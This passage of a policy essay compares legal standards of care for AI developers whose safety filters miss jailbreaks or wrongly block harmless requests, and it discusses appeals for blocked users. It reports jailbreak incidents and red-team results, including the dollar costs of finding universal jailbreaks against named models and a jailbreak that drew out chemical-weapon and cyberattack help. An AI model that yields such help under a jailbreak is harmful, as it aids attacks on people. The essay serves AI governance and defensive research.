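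Not every auditor can refuse payment, since somebody has to pay for 3,000 hours of expert work. A regulator could collect a fee from every large developer and assign the auditors itself. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff who will work on its premises, officially to screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. That is reasonable as long as OpenAI can't also use it to turn away the harshest critics. OpenAI has closer relations with Goodfire, another of its four assessors. Mowshowitz says Goodfire's work looks a lot like a contract job, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and mentions a press report that OpenAI had considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion.

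Developers and auditors both have secrets to protect. METR (2026) sorts what it learns from companies into six levels of confidentiality and refers to unreleased models by code names. An auditor's test requests need similar protection from the developer. If a developer knows the 3,000 requests in advance, it can train the filter to stop exactly those, and a perfect score will not show whether the filter stops any others. But the requests pass through the developer's servers and stay in the logs, so the rules for an audit would have to forbid training on them, and auditors would have to replace a good part of the set each year.

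Keeping every failure secret would make the audit less useful, because the developer can't fix weaknesses it doesn't know about. As a compromise, the auditor could disclose a random half of the failures and withhold the rest. Suppose the filter missed 40 requests and the auditor discloses 20. If the next version stops all 20 and 18 of the others, the developer has probably fixed the underlying weaknesses, but if it stops all 20 and only two of the others, the developer has mostly fixed just the disclosed cases.

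## Possible standards of care compared

Regulators can learn from the record of copyright upload filters because these filters have much in common with AI safety filters. Both handle far more material than people could check and often lack the context needed to settle doubtful cases. The firms that run them also usually have more to fear from missing material they should block than from blocking material they should allow.

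Copyright owners, however, do much of the work of identifying violations, which AI developers have to do alone. Husovec (2018) points out in *The Promises of Algorithmic Copyright Enforcement* that a platform has no complete list of protected works and can't know which uses an owner has licensed or chosen to tolerate. Even under "notice and staydown", where a platform must keep a work off its service after a complaint, the owner has to send the first notice. An AI developer has no reference database to match requests against, and the future victims of an attack can't send it a notice. The closest equivalent is a researcher's report of a jailbreak, after which the developer can't claim it wasn't told.

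Removal after a complaint also works much worse for private conversations with a chatbot than for public videos. Pirates and attackers both adapt to filters, but a pirate needs the video to stay online, while an attacker needs the answer only once.

Some developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a model, which lets anyone run a copy without the filter. YouTube, by contrast, doesn't give its users a copy of the site without Content ID. Someone refused by one model may turn to an open-weight model, so a stricter filter may prevent less harm than the number of requests it blocks suggests. Developers can't fix copies that people have already downloaded, so they have to take most of the care with an open-weight model before they release it.

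### A ten-day delay

The possible standards of care are easiest to compare by applying them to the same case. The model from the earlier examples receives 100 million requests a day and wrongly blocks about 100,000 of them. On 1 March a researcher reports a jailbreak. By evening the developer's engineers have a fix, but it would double the wrong blocks to 200,000 a day, so the managers decide to wait for a more precise one. On 11 March a user uses the same jailbreak to get help with a cyberattack that does $20 million of damage to a hospital. The fix would have stopped him, but the delay spared honest users about a million wrong blocks.

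The harm in the example is invented, but something similar happened in June 2026. Researchers at Amazon got Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, reports that the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from the model after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone from 12 June until 1 July. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

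### A numerical ceiling on errors

A legislature could set maximum rates for misses and wrong blocks. The nearest proposal in the copyright literature is Husovec's, under which platforms would accept takedown notices written by software only if the notices met quality conditions backed by effective sanctions. He considers automation desirable where its errors are negligible and would extend it one area at a time as the technology improves.

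GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, recommends in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* that developers report results on shared benchmarks. These results would include how often their safeguards wrongly block harmless prompts and separate figures for each category of biological risk. The paper recommends reporting these results but not limits on them, so a legislature would have to set those.

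Suppose the law allowed a filter to miss up to 1% of the harmful requests in a benchmark and to block up to 0.15% of harmless traffic. Unavoidable misses would count toward the 1% limit, but they would have no consequence unless the total exceeded it. The fixed limit on wrongful blocking would protect users without requiring them to prove an injury.

In the ten-day case, the filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless requests, and the fix would have raised this to 0.2%, above the ceiling. Strangely, the developer would have broken the law by deploying the fix, so waiting kept it compliant. The jailbreak would not affect the measured miss rate unless the benchmark included it.

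A ceiling on the wrong-block rate is also easy to manipulate. A developer can halve its rate by adding 100 million automated requests to summarise emails, while still blocking as many biologists as before. A small company that sells a model only to virologists may exceed the limit because all its users ask difficult questions, while a general chatbot that wrongly blocks virologists just as often passes because most of its users ask for things like recipes. Separate limits for each field would help with both problems.

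Even then, services differ so much in their harmful traffic that any single number will be wrong for many of them. A ceiling would still be useful if exceeding it only obliged the developer to justify its filter to a regulator, without counting as a breach, but the regulator would need some other standard to judge the justification.

### The state of the art

Regulators could also require whatever defences the better developers already use. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, proposes a minimum of this kind in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The group ran several hundred thousand attack prompts against four models and estimated how much an attacker with the same tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field.

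FAR.AI jailbroke Grok 4.5 in every field tested for $58, and in cybersecurity alone for $24. It jailbroke Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one by the same method would cost more than $14,000. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards covers only attacks that some developers already defend against in their products.

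FAR.AI says that meeting this minimum does not certify a model as secure, and there is evidence for that. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentions a universal jailbreak that obtained help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had met the minimum. (Gleave is FAR.AI's chief executive.) Failing to meet it is much more informative, because a developer whose filter falls to a $24 attack that its competitors stop will struggle to claim that it took care.

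Under this standard, an unavoidable miss is not a breach, because no competitor would have stopped it either. In the ten-day case, if other developers already had a good defence against the jailbreak, the developer was in breach before the researcher contacted it. If the jailbreak was new to everyone, the developer would not be in breach even after ten months, unless the standard also covered how quickly competitors repair their filters.

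The leaderboard ranks models by how much they cost to break, so a developer could rise in it by refusing every question about chemistry. A legislature that adopted such a standard would have to add a test for harmless requests that are wrongly blocked. The leading firms could also tacitly agree not to deploy an expensive defence, since each firm would only have to match defences already in use. Judge Hand's tugboat ruling prevents this in negligence law by allowing a court to find a whole industry careless.

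Smaller firms may object that they can't keep up. According to FAR.AI, the strongest safeguards it tested took more than a year of steady investment. FAR.AI replies that the methods are public and later developers can copy them. This is fair for known attacks, but employing people to watch for new ones at night costs much more than copying a published classifier design. A small firm with a weak model should not need such a team, so the minimum standard should depend on what the model can do.

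### Reasonable care, judged by process

Under a process standard, a court examines how the developer tested, monitored and repaired its filter. Kierans and colleagues take this approach from cybersecurity, where, in their view, liability depends on continuous monitoring, proper handling of reported vulnerabilities and a duty to patch. They also cite the precedent of nuclear power, where operators remain liable for harm caused by third parties if the operators failed to secure the plant.

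*Operational Agency* (2026) would hold an AI developer to the care of a prudent expert and treat "brittle" safeguards as evidence of a breach. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers the developer's defence that a user's jailbreak broke the chain of causation. The developer would have to prove who the user was, that the user jailbroke the model, and possibly that the model's safeguards had been sufficient. If courts require proof of sufficient safeguards, a developer with a poor record of testing and repair can't avoid liability by blaming the user.

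A miss that no reasonable process would have prevented is not a breach. Under the Hand formula, wrong blocks are part of the burden, so they count in the developer's favour. If each wrong block costs a user one dollar, the delay spared users about $1 million, so waiting was reasonable only if the chance of a $20 million attack in those ten days was below 5%. A court would have to judge that chance by what the managers knew on 1 March, which is hard once everyone knows about the hospital.

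The court should also consider interim measures, such as applying the fix only to new accounts or asking staff to look for the reported technique. Suppose applying the fix only to new accounts would have stopped this attacker but caused 100,000 wrong blocks over the ten days, costing users $100,000. It would have been worth doing if the chance of the attack was above 0.5%. A developer might therefore have a good reason to delay the full fix and still be negligent for doing nothing in the meantime.

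Companies can game this standard by producing paperwork. AI Frontiers warns of "accountability theatre", and Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before Fukushima, where formal compliance coexisted with the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Companies can also avoid learning about flaws in their filters. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to xAI's safety address, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suspect that fear of liability may partly explain such silences, although an understaffed safety team would explain them too. Courts can remove the advantage of ignoring reports by counting the ten days from a report's arrival, whether or not anyone read it.

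A process standard is fairly manageable for small firms. A court can expect less testing from a company of three people than from OpenAI, while still expecting the smaller company to read its email and install a supplier's update. The drawback is that nobody can tell small firms in advance whether a ten-day delay is too long.

Better data would reduce this uncertainty. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports of jailbreaks, grade them, notify every affected developer and publish how long developers took to repair each model. A similar centre has coordinated responses to software vulnerabilities since 1988. If the clearinghouse's figures showed that developers usually repair comparable jailbreaks in three days, a developer that took ten days would need a good explanation.

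### A safe harbour for certified practice

Henderson, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation Models and Fair Use*, suggest a safe harbour for AI models that might reproduce copyrighted works, reasoning that even strong technical measures can't remove all risk of infringement. The protection would depend on how strong the measures are, so developers couldn't get it with a token filter. They also warn against overzealous filtering and would let through parodies, facts and short quotations used for commentary. Certification based on their proposal would therefore require testing for material wrongly blocked as well as infringements missed.

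Illinois's SB 3444 was a much weaker version. According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, it would shield a developer from liability for "critical harms" that the developer did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if the developer had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Experts told Fortune (2026) that this was a "very low" bar and that the bill was unlikely to pass. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that OpenAI testified for the bill in April 2026 and later retreated, while Anthropic lobbied against it from the start.

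The developer in the ten-day case would probably escape liability under terms like those of SB 3444. Recklessness usually means consciously disregarding a serious risk, and the managers could say they weighed the risk against a million wrong blocks and kept working on a repair. A developer would be even less likely to be liable for an unavoidable miss.

Under the American copyright safe harbour, a host that learns of an infringement loses its protection unless it acts quickly. That condition is worth copying. An AI certificate could lapse for a particular jailbreak if the developer neither repaired nor contained it within, say, seven days of a credible report. Under this rule, the developer would have lost its protection by 11 March, though the hospital would still have to prove negligence.

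Developers could try to game certification by choosing the most lenient certifier or by loosening the filter after the inspection. The fee would take a larger share of a small firm's revenue than of Anthropic's, but so would the lawsuit that the certificate prevents. AI Frontiers also points to a shortage of qualified independent auditors. Large developers would probably hire the few available, and small firms would have to wait.

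The main danger is that a certified developer stops improving its filters while attackers keep improving their methods. Short-lived certificates and the seven-day condition would reduce this danger, but only if the certifier keeps its tests up to date. A certifier that updates its tests once a year would spend much of that year approving filters based on how they handle old attacks.

### Strict liability with insurance

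Under strict liability, the hospital recovers its $20 million if the model's help caused the attack. It does not matter whether the developer waited ten days or ten minutes, or whether the miss was avoidable. Supporters think this is fair because the developer profits from the model and the hospital does not.

The main difficulty with strict liability is that it can give a developer reason to apply a fix that does more harm than it prevents, because other people bear most of that harm. In the earlier example, each wrong block did one dollar of harm, of which the developer bore only five cents, so a million wrong blocks cost the developer $50,000. If the chance of the attack was 1%, the developer's expected liability was $200,000. A developer guided by money would therefore have applied the fix at once, imposing $1 million of wrong blocks to prevent $200,000 of expected damage. A negligence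 court that accepted the same figures would excuse the delay, and the hospital would recover nothing, whereas strict liability would compensate it.

Insurance might improve the developer's choices. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers make policyholders more careful. Insurance normally weakens the incentive to take care because the insurer pays for the damage (moral hazard). Insurers can counteract this by inspecting the developer, charging more for a worse filter, requiring certain practices or refusing to pay when the developer breaks the policy's terms. For example, a policy might require repairs within three days, and the developer that waited ten days would have to pay the hospital itself.

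Trout finds that insurers reduce harm most where the loss would be catastrophic and the victims are not customers, because market pressure does the least to make firms careful in those cases. He recommends a narrow mandate requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual insurer they own together. A $20 million loss would probably be too small for such a scheme. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though he says it did not fund the research.

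The critics Trout cites have found insurers that underpriced risks to win customers, and others that encouraged clients to comply superficially or hide information. A developer could also insure itself through a "pure captive", an insurer that it owns and that covers nobody else. Trout would ban this because no outsider would have money at stake or a reason to inspect the filter. His narrow mandate would spare small firms the premiums, but under strict liability one serious miss could bankrupt them if they were uninsured.

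Nobody has reliable data for pricing an AI catastrophe. Trout responds that insurers can revise their prices as evidence accumulates, while statutes are slow to change. Revising prices works well for frequent, modest losses but much less well for a disaster that may happen once or never. Even an accurate price would leave out the harm done when filters block legitimate requests, unless the law made developers pay for that too.

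### Duties that rise with severity

A tiered rule would let the developer take its time fixing a minor jailbreak but require it to act within hours on a dangerous one. CNAS proposes grading each jailbreak by how many kinds of request it works for, whether it keeps working in long conversations and when AI agents work independently, how dangerous the resulting help is, and how many people can obtain the method. The government's response would range from asking for a patch to checking users' identities or cutting off public access.

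Anthropic has drafted a similar scale for cybersecurity, which runs from 0 to 4, with each level several times as serious as the one below. The scale compares the help an attacker gets with what other tools already offer. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had made a model find the flaw before anyone else could, but today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. GovAI adds that requirements should rise as a model becomes more helpful for biological work. It also recommends that developers report on each version of a product separately, since users may get the same model with different safeguards.

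Under a tiered rule, the verdict in the ten-day case depends on facts that mostly don't count under the other standards. If the jailbreak gave amateurs a working attack they couldn't get elsewhere, and the method was spreading online, the developer should have accepted 100,000 more wrong blocks a day and applied the fix on 1 March. If several other models would have given the same help, waiting was reasonable, even though the hospital suffered the same damage. An unavoidable miss is not a breach, but the developer has a duty to respond once it learns of the miss.

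Developers have a reason to underrate the severity of jailbreaks in their own systems. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that companies already grade the reports they receive by inconsistent and often secret criteria. Anthropic's draft limits this a little, because anyone who overrides the calculated score may only raise it. But all four of its criteria concern attackers, and none measures the burden a repair would place on honest users. A regulator who adopted the scale would need to consider that burden too when deciding how fast to demand a repair, particularly in the middle levels.

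A tiered rule would place lighter requirements on small firms with weak models, because jailbreaking a weak model rarely gives an attacker anything new. A small firm with a highly capable model would have to meet nearly the same standard as a large one, because an attack that disables a hospital's computers does the same harm whatever the size of the firm that built the model. The small firm may still consider this unfair.

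Severity can be hard to judge in the first days after a report, when that judgment matters most. In June, Anthropic described the reported bypass as narrow and said that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit code. The government stressed that the report came from a highly credible partner. An independent body running the same tests on several models could have settled much of this dispute quickly. Until such a body has graded a report, a developer could apply a restriction that expires after a few days unless the grade justifies keeping it.

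### Where the verdicts differ

| Standard | Is the developer at fault or liable in the ten-day case? | Unavoidable miss | Wrong blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error ceiling | No; the fix itself would have broken the limit | Counts towards the limit | Limited directly |
| State of the art | Only if competitors already had a good defence | No breach | Ignored unless the test covers them |
| Reasonable care | Yes, if the chance of attack was above 5% or a cheaper measure was available | No breach | Count as part of the burden |
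| Safe harbour | Protected, unless the certificate sets a repair deadline | Protected | Ignored unless the certificate limits them |
| Strict liability | Yes | Developer pays | Ignored |
| Tiered rule | Yes for a severe jailbreak, no for a minor one | No breach before discovery | More acceptable as severity rises |

If the developer had never heard of the jailbreak and could not have found it, only strict liability would make it pay the hospital. If the jailbreak had been trivial and the developer had applied the fix on 1 March, wrongly blocking a million requests, it would clearly have violated only the error ceiling.

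The length of the delay matters directly under reasonable care, the tiered rule and a safe harbour with a deadline. All three require a reliable record of when the report arrived, what the developer knew and when a fix was ready. For an open-weight model that users have already downloaded, the delay hardly matters under any standard, because the developer can't install the fix on users' computers. A court would instead have to ask whether the developer should have released the model in that form.

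### What developers owe to users they wrongly block

Under all six standards, a wrongly blocked user still has no answer to her question. To get one, she needs an appeal procedure, and the obvious model is the one used for copyright disputes. In Germany, a clip that a user has flagged as lawful normally stays online during the dispute, so at worst an infringing song or film clip stays up a week too long.

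Under the same rule, an AI developer would answer a request about a pathogen first and check later. If the user was lying, a later decision against him would achieve nothing, because he would already have the answer. The developer should therefore keep a potentially dangerous answer blocked during the review, even though this makes honest users wait.

Malicious users may also make up a much larger share of appeals than of blocks. In the earlier example, a filter blocks about 100,000 harmless and 950 harmful requests a day. Suppose half of the malicious users appeal, but only 1% of the honest ones do, since most just rephrase the question. The reviewers then receive 475 malicious appeals and 1,000 honest ones, so harmful requests make up about a third of appeals, compared with under 1% of blocks. If the reviewers wrongly grant 5% of the malicious appeals, they release about 24 dangerous answers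 a day, in addition to the 50 that the filter already lets through.

Attackers can learn from an appeal even if they lose it. According to CNAS, the UK AI Security Institute developed a method in February 2026 that improves a jailbreak using only the model's responses. An appeals office that explained exactly which words had triggered the filter would give attackers much better information than a bare refusal. A copyright owner, by contrast, loses little by telling an uploader which song matched.

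These risks affect what developers should tell users. A plain notice that a filter has intervened tells an attacker very little, because he can usually see that he didn't get what he asked for. But the notice matters a great deal to an honest user. If a filter diverts requests to a weaker model, as Fable 5's does, a programmer who gets no notice might mistake that model's answer for the best one available.

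The notice should also give a general reason for the block. A security researcher who sees "Blocked as a request about exploiting software" learns that she needs a different kind of access, and a novelist who sees "Blocked as a request about self-harm" learns that the filter has misclassified her chapter. The developer can show the score, the threshold and the triggering phrase to an auditor but not to the user.

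How quickly and generously the developer reviews a block should depend on the kind of request. Anthropic's cybersecurity rules, for example, treat debugging and log analysis as benign, so any block there is probably a mistake. A second classifier could recheck such a request within seconds and release the answer without human review. By contrast, Anthropic intends to block everyone's requests to develop ransomware or sabotage a power grid. No individual appeal should unlock those, but users should still be able to report that the filter misunderstood them.

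Penetration testing, in which a company pays experts to break into its own systems, is the hardest category. Anthropic acknowledges that it is everyday professional work and that only the context separates it from crime. Anthropic expects Fable 5 to block such work until the company can limit access to people it knows to be legitimate. A reviewer can't verify the context from one prompt, since a criminal can also claim to have permission. Checking the person once, through verified access, makes more sense than judging each request. GovAI recommends such programmes for vetted researchers, with additional oversight wherever the developer loosens the model's own restrictions.

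People who fail verification also need to be told why and to have a different reviewer check the decision. The answer should come within days, because a researcher may be waiting to start work. This review is safer than an appeal over a single prompt, since the applicant can submit evidence about herself without learning what separates allowed prompts from blocked ones.

Human review is affordable if the developer reserves it for cases that need it. Reviewing the 1,475 daily appeals in the example at ten minutes each would take about 31 people working eight-hour days. If an automatic recheck settled two-thirds of them, about ten people could handle the rest.

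If a filter blocks a biology teacher who wants to explain an antibody, the block should be rechecked automatically. If the block remains, she should be able to report the mistake with one click, without sending Anthropic proof of employment. The developer should count these reports by subject. If thousands of blocked users are asking about school biology, correcting the filter will help them more than deciding their appeals one by one.
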